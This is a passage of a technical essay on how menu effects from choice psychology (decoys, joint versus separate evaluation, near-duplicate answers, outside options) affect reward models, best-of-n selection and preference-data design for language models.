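Sen's other kind of reason is that a menu can carry information about the options on it. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders chicken when the only other dish is steak. When the menu also lists frog's legs, the diner orders steak, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak well.

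This applies to candidate answers. Suppose answer A recommends bleach for a wine-stained wool jumper, answer B recommends cold water and detergent, and a third answer mentions that bleach destroys wool. Annotators who see all three may switch from A to B. A selector that made the same switch would help the user, because following A would ruin the jumper whether or not the user saw the third answer.

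However, bleach is bad for wool whatever else is on the menu. If annotators had known this from the start, they would have preferred B in the pair too, and a pointwise scorer could have learned to rank B first in every menu. The example therefore supports giving annotators better information more than it supports scores that change with the menu.

The case for using the other candidates is stronger when the selector is uncertain. Suppose it cannot determine which of two names is the correct answer, and three further answers all give the same name. If each of the three is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, that name is correct with a probability of 93%. If the three are always right or wrong together, the probability is still only 70%. Samples from one model probably fall between these cases, so agreement is useful evidence but easy to overrate.

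A useful test is whether the reason for switching would still hold for someone who reads only the returned answer. Damage from bleach and agreement between independent answers both pass this test, but B looking good beside a worse version of itself does not.

Researchers can't always tell from choices alone whether a near-copy that omits a warning informs readers, by making them notice that the warning matters, or just gives them an easy comparison. They could test this by telling readers about the danger before they choose. If the near-copy then stops changing their choice, it was probably working as information. Simonson and Tversky's microwave experiment had a similar control, because participants had already looked at all the ovens, and their choices still shifted.

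### What people infer from a bad option

People also draw conclusions about whoever put a menu together. Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024), in *Social inferences from choice context*, asked 402 people to imagine shopping for binoculars on Amazon. Some saw two pairs from an unfamiliar seller, one cheaper and the other more powerful. Others also saw a third pair, which cost more than the powerful pair and magnified slightly less.

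The third pair produced the usual attraction effect. When participants had to choose a pair to buy from this seller, the share choosing the decoy's more attractive neighbour rose from 72% to 84%. But the share who would rather keep looking at other sellers also rose, from 74.5% to 83.0%. Average distrust of the seller rose from 3.4 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale, and participants expected the seller's binoculars to be worse.

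With the decoy, the target's share of choices within the menu rose, but fewer people were willing to buy. If the people willing to buy had the same tastes as everyone else, 18% of participants would have bought the target without the decoy (72% of 25.5%) and only 14% with it. A researcher who looked only at choices within the menu would conclude that the decoy helped.

In a later experiment, Bogard and colleagues report that the loss of trust depends on why people think the seller included the bad option. Nobody deliberately includes a bad candidate in best-of-n, so its presence isn't evidence about anyone's motives, but it can be evidence about the model's competence. If four of a model's sixteen answers to a medical question are absurd, that is a reason to trust the other twelve less, and perhaps to return no answer at all, but not to prefer B to A.

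### Judging answers together or alone

Even without a decoy, people can rank two options one way when they see them side by side (joint evaluation) and the other way when they see them separately (separate evaluation). Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces of ice cream, and another overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces.

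Students who saw only one of the servings would pay an average of $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. Hsee argues that few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. Seeing the two servings together makes the amounts easy to compare.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) replicated both halves of the ice-cream result in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, but the preference for the smaller serving in separate evaluation was less than half as large (0.32 standard deviations, against 0.74 originally). In the dinnerware experiment, the preference for the larger set in joint evaluation was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a 2025 conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not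 the control condition*, one of the replicators suggested that this weak result casts doubt on the proposed mechanism.

The experiment most similar to judging chatbot answers used second-hand music dictionaries. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, described one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and another with 10,000 entries that looked new. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. People who saw only one tended to offer more for the dictionary that looked new, though that difference alone was not significant. Readers might likewise prefer a clumsily formatted answer with more correct detail when comparing it with a tidier one, but rate it lower when they see only one answer, because they can see the formatting at once but may not know how much detail to expect.

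A user who reads one answer is mostly in separate evaluation, but best-of-n shouldn't necessarily return whatever people like most in separate evaluation. A person who gets the 8-ounce serving has more ice cream, even if the cup looks disappointing. Likewise, a user who gets the jumper answer with the hot-water warning has more useful information, even if the answer looks disappointing on its own.

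*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives an example that points the other way. A shop sells two loudspeakers at the same price. One is ugly but sounds slightly better, and customers can hear the difference only by playing both. Many buy the ugly one. At home they have nothing to compare it with, so they don't notice the better sound, but they see the ugly box every day. The paper concludes that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, and that separate evaluation may be better for choosing what people will enjoy when they have nothing to compare it with.

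Whether annotators should judge chatbot answers side by side or separately therefore depends on how the answers differ. A wrong dose or a missing warning harms users who don't notice it, so annotators should compare answers if that helps them find such errors. A slightly livelier phrase is more like the loudspeaker's sound, because readers notice it only next to a duller one. Side-by-side votes probably give such differences too much weight.

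*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes the general problem, which is that people compare options side by side and so mispredict how they will feel about one of them alone. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one attempt, with a mixed outcome, in its *Distinction Bias* entry. One experiment in that attempt did find that people who compared sales of 80 and 160 books overestimated how much the difference would affect someone's happiness.

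### Even a pair is a menu

A pointwise reward model scores each answer without reference to the other candidates, but it is trained on the choices of people who saw two answers at once. If comparing answers side by side makes annotators give more weight to small differences in detail, the model will learn to give them more weight too.

Developers could instead ask annotators to rate one answer at a time, without showing them any other answer to the same prompt. This is closer to what the user does, though annotators would still have some basis for comparison. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another remembers the earlier ones. Regular chatbot users also remember previous answers, and a user who asks for a second version has two to compare.

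The drawback of separate ratings is that annotators may miss whatever is hard to judge alone. Another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe suggests that telling annotators the range of a quality could help. Of two CD players, one had less distortion and the other held more discs. People who saw only one player would pay $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs, while people who saw both would pay more for the clearer one ($228 versus $204). When the researchers told everyone the range of distortion in players on the market, even people who saw only one player offered more for the clearer one ($222 versus $177).

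An annotator could get similar help from a list of facts a good answer should contain, or from a few sample answers of known quality. Either would help the annotator notice a missing warning without also drawing attention to every small difference in style. Eickhoff's search experiment gives some reason to try this, since workers agreed with experts more often when they judged documents one at a time than when they judged them beside a decoy.

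### When the user does see the menu

Some products show the user several candidates. An image generator may return four pictures, and an email program may suggest three short replies. The user then actually chooses from a menu, so a developer who wants to predict that choice needs a model of how people choose from menus. If a decoy makes one picture more popular, the prediction should include that effect.

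A company that can predict such an effect could also exploit it, by adding a poor picture to steer users towards one that is cheaper to produce. The users would gain nothing, and the binoculars experiment suggests that the company might not either, if people who notice the poor option trust the rest less and leave.

The developer's task also changes from finding the best answer to finding the best set. Suppose 60% of users want a realistic picture and 40% want a cartoon. A single picture should be realistic, but adding a second realistic picture would satisfy no one new, while adding a cartoon could satisfy the other 40%. The two highest-scoring pictures may both be realistic, so taking the top two by score would be a mistake even if the scores were perfect. Sea urchin replaced a second kind of tuna on the sushi menu for the same reason.

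Sen's point about information also applies more strongly here. If a user asks for a crane, meaning the machine, and all four pictures show a bird, the user learns that the request was ambiguous and can rephrase it. With only one picture, the user might think the generator had made an odd mistake.

### Returning nothing

Ordinary best-of-n always returns one of the candidates, even if all of them are bad. A Bradley–Terry model cannot detect this, because its scores are only relative. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) solves the problem by letting the annotator reject every answer. Economists call this an outside option, like leaving a shop without buying anything.

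Rejecting everything gets a fixed score of 0, and exp 0 is 1, so the softmax becomes

P(A | S) = exp r(A) / (1 + sum of exp r(j) over every answer j in S).

The score r(A) now has an absolute meaning as the log-odds of choosing A over rejecting everything, so an answer with a positive score counts as acceptable under the model. An ordinary reward model would not distinguish the two pairs of answers in the table, because in both pairs A gets 73% of the votes that go to either answer.

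| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Training still lowers −log P(choice), where the choice can be an answer or a rejection. An earlier public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its creators used it only to remove those cases. Rho and Lee also warn developers not to balance the data by discarding rejections. Dropping half of them at random would raise every score by log 2, or about 0.7, making some unacceptable answers appear acceptable.

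Their experiment used simulated annotators rather than people. A small language model, Gemma 3 270M, was meant to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and scores below 0 counted as unacceptable. For each simulated choice, the researchers added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the score of 0 assigned to rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

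Bad picks that the reward model scored as acceptable became more common as n grew, as one would expect from a larger search. They rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, although the average quality of the picks improved.

To reduce these false acceptances, the system generates answers in batches and raises the score threshold as the total grows. Suppose that only 3% of answers to difficult prompts score above zero. The best of sixteen independent answers then has a 39% chance of scoring above zero. Rho and Lee raise the threshold until the best answer has only a 3% chance of passing, so only about the top 0.2% of scores on difficult prompts can pass. In the experiment, the best of the first 16 answers had to score above 0.60. If it failed, the system generated 16 more, and the best of all 32 had to score above 0.75. If that failed too, the system could return nothing.

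The table shows the results for a budget of 32 answers. The first row follows from the second by adding back the answers the system withheld. The paper reports using 1,000 test prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000.

| Rule | Good answers returned | Good answers withheld | Bad answers returned | Bad answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the top answer | 1,613 | 0 | 387 | 0 |
| Return it if it scores above 0 | 1,539 | 74 | 210 | 177 |
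| Two batches with raised thresholds | 1,053 | 548 | 63 | 336 |

The reported 70% cut in reliability failures is the drop from 210 bad answers to 63. But the system also withheld 474 more good answers, about three for every bad one it avoided. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for a medical chatbot that can pass the question to a doctor, but probably not for a tool that suggests film reviews.

The comparison also understates the effect of the outside option and overstates that of the batches. The last two rules use the same reward model, so the 70% comes from the stricter thresholds. Two batches with the threshold left at 0 produced 225 false acceptances, slightly more than a single batch. The outside option makes zero a meaningful threshold, and withholding answers below it avoids 177 bad answers but loses 74 good ones. That is a much better trade-off, at least with a simulated annotator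 whose choices follow the model's own formula.

Real annotators may not follow this model. It satisfies IIA, which Rho and Lee call a tolerable approximation, though they note that similar answers would need a richer model. Someone who rejects an answer will normally reject its copies too, but under the formula, a person who accepts a bad answer 27% of the time on its own would accept one of two copies 42% of the time and one of sixteen copies 85% of the time.

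The formula also implies regularity, but adding the inferior pair in the binoculars experiment violated it by increasing the share of people who wanted to look elsewhere. Annotators who see a terrible answer might likewise become more willing to reject a decent one beside it. A reward model trained on their choices would then have too high a standard for a user who sees only the decent answer.

The formula also works for a menu with a single answer, which the annotator either accepts or rejects. Rho and Lee's model allows this, although every menu in their experiment had two answers. Single-answer menus would put the annotator in nearly the same position as the user. If IIA held, an answer would get the same score from single-answer menus as from larger ones, so collecting both kinds of data would show how much an answer's acceptability depends on the answers shown with it.

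## Does training on choices from larger sets help?

A developer who wants a reward model to choose well among sixteen answers could train it on people's choices from larger sets instead of pairs. Annotators then provide more information about each prompt, and unlike pairwise choices, choices from three answers can show which answers appeal to the same people. But developers usually fit these choices with a model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a set contains near-copies, that model can give the less popular kind of answer the higher score.

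### Picks and rankings

In list-wise feedback, an annotator can pick the best of k answers, rank the best few, or rank them all. In some of the final evaluations in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people already compared four texts at a time. The best-known use of rankings is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt because this collected comparisons faster.

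The developers then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. A labeller reads four answers to produce six comparisons, instead of the twelve in six separate pairs. But the six comparisons come from one person's view of the same four texts, so they contain less information than six independent votes. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but require more work from annotators.

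The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks. A person picks the best answer according to the softmax, then the best of those left, and so on. For answers y1 to yk, listed from best to worst,

P(y1, ..., yk) = product over i from 1 to k of
exp r(yi) / (exp r(yi) + ... + exp r(yk)).

In the jumper example, where the exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 1.82 and 1, the chance of the ranking A, B, C under Plackett–Luce is 2.72/5.54 × 1.82/2.82, or 32%. With two answers, Plackett–Luce is the Bradley–Terry model. Every pick follows the softmax, so Plackett–Luce satisfies IIA. *Follow the Winners* (2026) points out that this holds whatever function supplies the scores.

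If people choose this way, larger sets help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a reward model converges to the true scores whether developers fit whole rankings or split them into pairs, though fitting whole rankings is more efficient in very large samples. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) bounds how far the system's chosen answers fall short of the best ones. The bound shrinks with the square root of the set size, so it is half as large for sets of eight as for pairs. Earlier guarantees did not improve with larger sets, and some got worse.

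In experiments by Lee and colleagues, splitting rankings into pairs worked better than fitting them whole, the reverse of what the large-sample theory suggests. Their algorithm also chooses which answers to show, while Zhu and colleagues analyse a fixed dataset, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. When preferences are almost certain, small changes in some comparisons can greatly alter a model's predictions for others. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a proof that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley–Terry. All these results assume that choices satisfy IIA.

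### Near-copies and the wrong winner

Xu and colleagues show what can happen when they don't. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. A menu contains two near-identical answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's kind. The majority splits evenly between the two similar answers, so the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the picks. The softmax can match these shares exactly by scoring the minority's answer log(40/30), or 0.29, higher than each of the others. If people instead choose between one answer of each kind, they split 60 to 40, and the majority's answer scores 0.41 higher.

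No individual's preference changes with the menu in this example, only the aggregate preference does. The minority's answer is picked most often on this menu, and the fitted scores predict the picks perfectly. But the scores are wrong for other menus, including the pair, and they are a poor guide to what a user should get, since 60% of users would prefer the other kind of answer.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short "no", while GPT-4 also said who Oppenheimer was. One training set contained 800 pairs of answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other contained 800 sets of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

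GPT-4 simulated the annotators by choosing the best answer from each set, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question 70% of the time. It picked an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether the set had two answers or four. IIA predicts that this share should rise to 88% in the sets of four, because if one GPT-4 answer beats a GPT-3.5 answer by 7 to 3, three GPT-4 answers should beat it by 21 to 3.

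On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices correctly, roughly what a model would achieve by always preferring GPT-4's answer. The one trained on sets of four was right less than 50% of the time because it tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. The paper presents only this prompt but says that others gave similar results.

### When do the scores reverse?

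Xu and colleagues also prove a general condition for the failure. Let p be the share of people who prefer the majority's kind of answer, and let q be the chance that a sampled answer is of that kind. With sets of k answers and unlimited data, the reward model favours the minority's kind if

p < (q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

The right-hand side is the average share of places that the majority's kind occupies on menus containing both kinds. A kind of answer therefore gets the lower score if its share of the picks is smaller than its share of the places. The table shows how large the majority must be to keep its kind from getting the lower score.

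| Answers per set | q = 50% | q = 60% | q = 80% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| 16 | 50% | 60% | 79% | 88% |

Pairs avoid this problem because a pair with both kinds of answer always has one of each. With larger sets, the problem gets worse as the language model gets better at writing what the majority wants, because more of the majority's answers compete with each other. In a simulation with p = 60% and q = 80%, Xu and colleagues trained language models against the fitted rewards. Models trained with pairs learned to write the majority's kind of answer, while models trained with larger sets learned to write the minority's. By the formula, sets of three give an exact tie at these values, and sets of four or more favour the minority.

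The Oppenheimer experiment fits the same rule. GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers in each set of four but got only about 70% of the picks. If each set had contained two answers from each model, 70% would have been more than enough. So the failure depends on the mix of answers in each set as well as the size of the set.

The proof assumes that people care only about the kind of answer, and that the reward model scores all answers of the same kind equally. Under similar assumptions, the failure also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

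Two other methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration both compare answers by how likely the language model is to write them. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, inclusive learning trains the model to make each wording of the majority's answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the minority's. If there are 10 ways to word the majority's answer and 100 ways to word the minority's, the model gives the majority's answer only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

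### Do full rankings avoid the problem?

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting feedback on larger sets into pairs might be more robust. In their example with three answers, this works when people rank all three but not when they only pick one. The table shows how much higher each near-copy scores than the minority's answer, assuming people rank the near-copies in random order.

| Feedback | How developers fit it | Near-copy's lead |
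|---|---|---|
| Separate votes on pairs | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |
| One pick from three | softmax | −0.29 |
| One pick from three | split into pairs | −0.29 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 |
| Full ranking of three | split into pairs | +0.41 |

A single pick shows only that the chosen answer beat the other two. Splitting the picks into pairs gives 40 votes for the minority's answer over the first near-copy, but only 30 for the reverse. The other 30 people in the majority picked the second near-copy, so their picks do not show that they also preferred the first to the minority's answer. Full rankings do show this, and splitting them into pairs recovers the true vote of 60 to 40.

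Fitting the rankings with Plackett–Luce also puts the right kind of answer first, but it implies a vote of 2 to 1 instead of 60 to 40. In closer cases this exaggeration can put the wrong kind first. With two near-copies and one other answer, Plackett–Luce ranks the near-copies first whenever more than 44% of people prefer them.

InstructGPT's method of splitting full rankings into pairs therefore avoids the error that Xu and colleagues found, but it can't remove menu dependence in individuals. If a decoy leads an annotator to rank the target above its competitor, the resulting pair records that changed preference. Developers would have to show the annotator only the target and competitor to find out which one they prefer without the decoy.

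### Giving near-copies less weight

Near-copies can also distort training on pairs, as they did in the experiment with descriptions of Paris. Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving each answer a weight based on how different it is from the rest. They represent answers as points in a space, with similar texts close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both its answers.

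In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, little more than the third answer had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting scores hardly change when someone adds a sufficiently close copy of an existing answer, and that the standard fit lacks this property. The proof assumes that people value nearby answers almost equally, and that the data includes the true vote share for every pair. Chatbot data usually has one vote per pair or none, so the researchers suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one option. The assumption about nearby answers could also fail. For example, a text that leaves out a warning about hot water may be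 very close to the original by a standard similarity measure, but people may value the two quite differently.

Their method applies to pairs, but similar weights could in principle correct single picks from larger sets. In the example with picks of 30%, 30% and 40%, suppose the softmax multiplies the exponential of each near-copy's score by one half. The best fit then gives the near-copies the same lead of 0.41 as training on separate pairs would. But the correction would exaggerate the scores of two similar answers if neither had reduced the other's share of picks.

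### Learning from ranks

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, propose a general method for training language models on picks and partial rankings. It works with any choice model that meets two conditions. The other answers on a menu may affect a choice only through their scores, and it must be practical to estimate those scores from choices. Tang and Feng tested the softmax and a model that uses only the order of the answers. In the second model, the chance of picking an answer from a menu S is

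P(A | S) = φ^d / (1 + φ + ... + φ^(k−1)),

where k is the number of answers on the menu, d is the number of them that rank above A, and φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the better of two answers gets 67% of the picks and the other gets 33%. If a third answer ranks between them, the shares from best to worst are 57%, 29% and 14%. The odds of best to worst rise from 2:1 to 4:1, so this model violates IIA. But a higher-ranked answer always gets more picks than a lower-ranked one, so the model cannot represent a reversal.

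Training on choices from larger sets doesn't solve the near-copy problem either. When people pick one answer from a fixed menu, the best-fitting order puts the most-picked answer first. If two near-copies get 30% of the picks each and the other answer gets 40%, the minority's answer again comes first.

In the experiments, language models wrote answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model that scores one answer at a time chose the best ones. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge picks the trained model's answers over those of an older version of GPT-4.

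| Choice model | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (DPO) | pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Softmax (DPO) | top two of five, split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Softmax | best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Softmax | top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Rank model | pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Rank model | best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
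| Rank model | top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

With the softmax, training on the best of five instead of pairs raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Larger sets made less difference with the rank model, which already did well with pairs. Asking for more than the top two did not help. The win rate was 52.6% with the top three of five and 51.1% with the top four, but these differences are within the margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise.

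Splitting the top two of five into pairs gave worse results than ordinary pairs. Overfitting may explain this, as with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs, but Tang and Feng did not isolate the cause. Results for other language models were mixed. With Gemma 2 9B, the rank model trained on the top two scored 59.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 56.1%, but after adjustment for length the rank model scored 55.6% and DPO 58.0%.

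These experiments can show the benefits of larger sets but few of the risks. The reward model that supplied the feedback gave each answer a fixed score, so its choices didn't reflect differing tastes or decoy effects. Tang and Feng also measured how well the trained models wrote, which may differ from how well a reward model selects among finished answers.

### Pairs built from larger sets

Developers also use larger sets to build pairs. They sample N answers, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives the reward that a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. If the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the same language model, then, up to a constant,

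r(A) = log(how often A is the chosen answer / how often the language model writes A).

If everyone agrees on the quality of each answer, a better answer gets a higher score for any N, but the gaps between scores grow with N. If each particular answer is rare, an answer that beats 90% of samples leads one that beats 50% by about (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), which is 0.6 for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16. The larger gaps don't affect best-of-n selection, but they would change the result of reinforcement learning even though people's opinions are the same.

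In practice, the rejected answer is usually chosen from the same N candidates, either at random or because it is the worst. The better answer then wins every comparison, so a reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores without limit. If the scores are bounded, the reward learned from random rejected answers approaches, as N grows, the reward learned when the rejected answers are fresh samples. If the rejected answer is always the worst, the learned reward instead approaches the log of the ratio of how often A is the best of N to how often it is the worst, which also gives better answers higher scores.

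Wider gaps make the order easier to learn from few pairs. But nearly all the pairs then include one of the very best answers, so the reward model learns less about how average answers compare. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 points higher with N = 2 than with N = 8. With answers to UltraFeedback prompts, larger sets helped when there were few pairs and made little difference when there were many. About 2,000 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,000 with N = 2.

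The paper therefore recommends a large N when preference labels are scarce. This advice is doubtful when people have to read text answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers for each of 2,048 prompts means reading 32,768 answers, twice as many as in 8,192 pairs. Finding the best of 16 by knockout tournament also takes 15 comparisons. The paper gives the number as about log₂ N, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. A large N makes more sense if a person can see the best option at a glance, as with some images.

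The mix of candidates also matters. The gap between two answers grows with the share of samples whose quality falls between them. In a safety experiment, adding more low-scoring candidates improved the reward model's accuracy at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, while adding more high-scoring candidates reduced it. The researchers think mediocre answers help because they fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

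The guarantee that better answers get higher scores assumes a single true reward, and it can fail when tastes differ. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, and the language model writes that kind 80% of the time. When people choose from two answers (N = 2), they pick the majority's kind 83% of the time, more often than the model writes it, so it gets the higher score. When they choose from four (N = 4), they pick it only 76% of the time, less often than the model writes it, so the minority's kind gets the higher score. Building pairs from the picks therefore leads to the same error Xu and colleagues found when fitting the picks directly.

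### When are larger sets worth collecting?

Larger sets are most useful when the answers differ in substance and annotators can rank them without much extra effort. In that case, a developer who wants the reward model to follow pairwise preferences should ask for full rankings and split them into pairs, or ask for single picks from sets without near-copies. Single picks are risky when one language model writes all the answers, because many of them may be near-copies. A set with four versions of one answer and one version of another can make the second answer look better than it is.

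Developers can check for this by having the same group of annotators vote on separate pairs. If a reward model trained on larger sets predicts those votes worse than one trained on the same number of pairs, the sets have probably introduced bias. Developers can also vary how many similar answers each set contains. If adding near-copies of an answer lowers its score, the fitted model is treating competition between similar answers as a sign of low quality.

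If a developer instead wants to predict which answer people would pick from a full menu, the split of 30%, 30% and 40% is correct information about that menu, and a model trained only on pairs would miss it. But a softmax fitted to those picks would still make wrong predictions once the number of near-copies changed. The developer would need choices from menus with different mixes of answers and a model that allows similar answers to split votes.

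## Do scorers that see all the candidates together choose better?

A joint scorer processes all the candidates together, so each candidate's score can depend on the others. The scores can then reflect differences that scoring each candidate separately would not detect, as well as preferences that change with the menu. In experiments so far, joint scorers have chosen better on some tasks and worse on others, and the answer format often mattered as much as being able to compare candidates.

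### Four ways to pick one answer

The table compares four ways of picking one answer from n. The third and fourth columns give the cost for sixteen answers.

| Method | Model calls | Calls for 16 | Answers read for 16 | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (pointwise) scores | n | 16 | 16 | one fixed ranking |
| Running champion or knockout | n − 1 | 15 | 30 | any verdict on a pair, but only for pairs that meet |
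| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 240 | any verdict on every pair |
| One joint reading | 1 | 1 | 16 | preferences that change with the menu |

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, shuffle the answers, compare the first two, and then compare each winner with the next answer until none are left. A knockout tournament needs the same number of calls but can run each round's comparisons in parallel.

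A knockout also leaves fewer chances for an error to eliminate the best answer. With sixteen answers, the best one has to win four comparisons in a knockout, but up to fifteen with a running champion if it comes early in the order. If it has a 95% chance of winning each comparison, independently, it is selected 81% of the time in a knockout and 67% of the time with a running champion when the order is random.

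Reading two answers together doesn't always make a model more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues trained some models to read both answers and name the better one, and others to score each answer separately. The models that read both were more accurate on RewardBench in only five of nine comparisons, and they were less accurate in all three that used the smallest base model. In Landesberg's tests, direct comparison helped when there were two answers to choose from but not when there were four.

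### When the order of comparisons decides the winner

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The winner of a knockout tournament then depends on which two answers are compared first.

| First comparison | Second comparison | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

When pairwise preferences among three answers form a cycle, a knockout always picks the answer left out of the first comparison. Comparing all pairs gives each answer one win, which shows that there is no clear winner. Scoring each answer separately never produces a cycle, but it doesn't reveal the conflict either. If one answer beats all the others, it wins the knockout in any order, even if the weaker answers form a cycle.

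In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge all six pairs in sets of four answers from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of sets and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. Another judge had a lower cycle rate with a prompt that recommended declaring a tie when in doubt than with one that encouraged more decisive judgments (2.3% against 6.7%), but it was also less accurate (76.8% against 85.7%).

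Liu and colleagues assume that most cycles are random errors but accept that some could be genuine, for example when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish the two, because a genuine cycle should recur. Even a genuine cycle is not evidence that the judge's preferences depend on the menu, since the judge saw only two answers each time.

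Their remedy is to look for a ranking that agrees with as many of the verdicts as possible, discard the verdicts that conflict with it, and score each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. This can't resolve the cycle of A, B and C on its own, because discarding any one of the three verdicts leaves a consistent ranking, and which one is discarded determines the winner.

### A task that separate scores cannot solve

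Suppose the task is to pick the median of three numbers. From 2, 5 and 8, the right choice is 5. If 1 replaces 8, the right choice is 2. A pointwise scorer scores each number on its own, so each number's score is the same in both menus. The scorer cannot be right in both, because it would have to score 5 above 2 in the first menu and below 2 in the second.

Comparing all pairs doesn't solve this if each pair gets the same verdict in every menu. An option has the most wins among three, without a tie, only if it beats both of the others. The number 5 would therefore have to beat 2 in the first menu and lose to it in the second.

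The example comes from *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), a study of models that help software agents choose tools and actions. The researchers tested whether models could learn tasks in which the right choice depends on the other candidates. They used pairs of menus in which replacing one candidate reverses the right choice between two others. In one task, the model had to pick the tool with the median fee. In the other, it had to pick the only tool whose function was not repeated in different words elsewhere on the menu.

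All the trained models started from the same small language model, with 2 billion parameters. The table shows how often they were right on both menus of a pair. The shifted tests used higher fees, different kinds of tools and new wording.

| Training data | Joint, familiar tests | Joint, shifted tests | Pointwise, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions only | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 10% median and duplicate tasks | 99.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
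| 50% median and duplicate tasks | 99.3% | 81.0% | 0% |

The joint model could read every candidate from the start, but it learned to use the others only after training on tasks that required it. Another design, which needs less compute, reads each candidate separately and then uses a small network to compare the resulting summaries. When the same tasks made up half its training data, this second design was right on both menus 8.6% of the time in familiar tests and never in shifted ones. One run with a lower learning rate reached 79.3% in familiar tests but only 3.3% in shifted ones, so it had mostly failed to learn a general rule.

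Picking the median is an artificial goal, because the right choice depends on the menu by definition. If a developer wants the most useful answer for someone who will see only that answer, the order of two answers should rarely reverse when the other candidates change, so the limitation of scoring answers separately will rarely matter.

### Results on ordinary decisions

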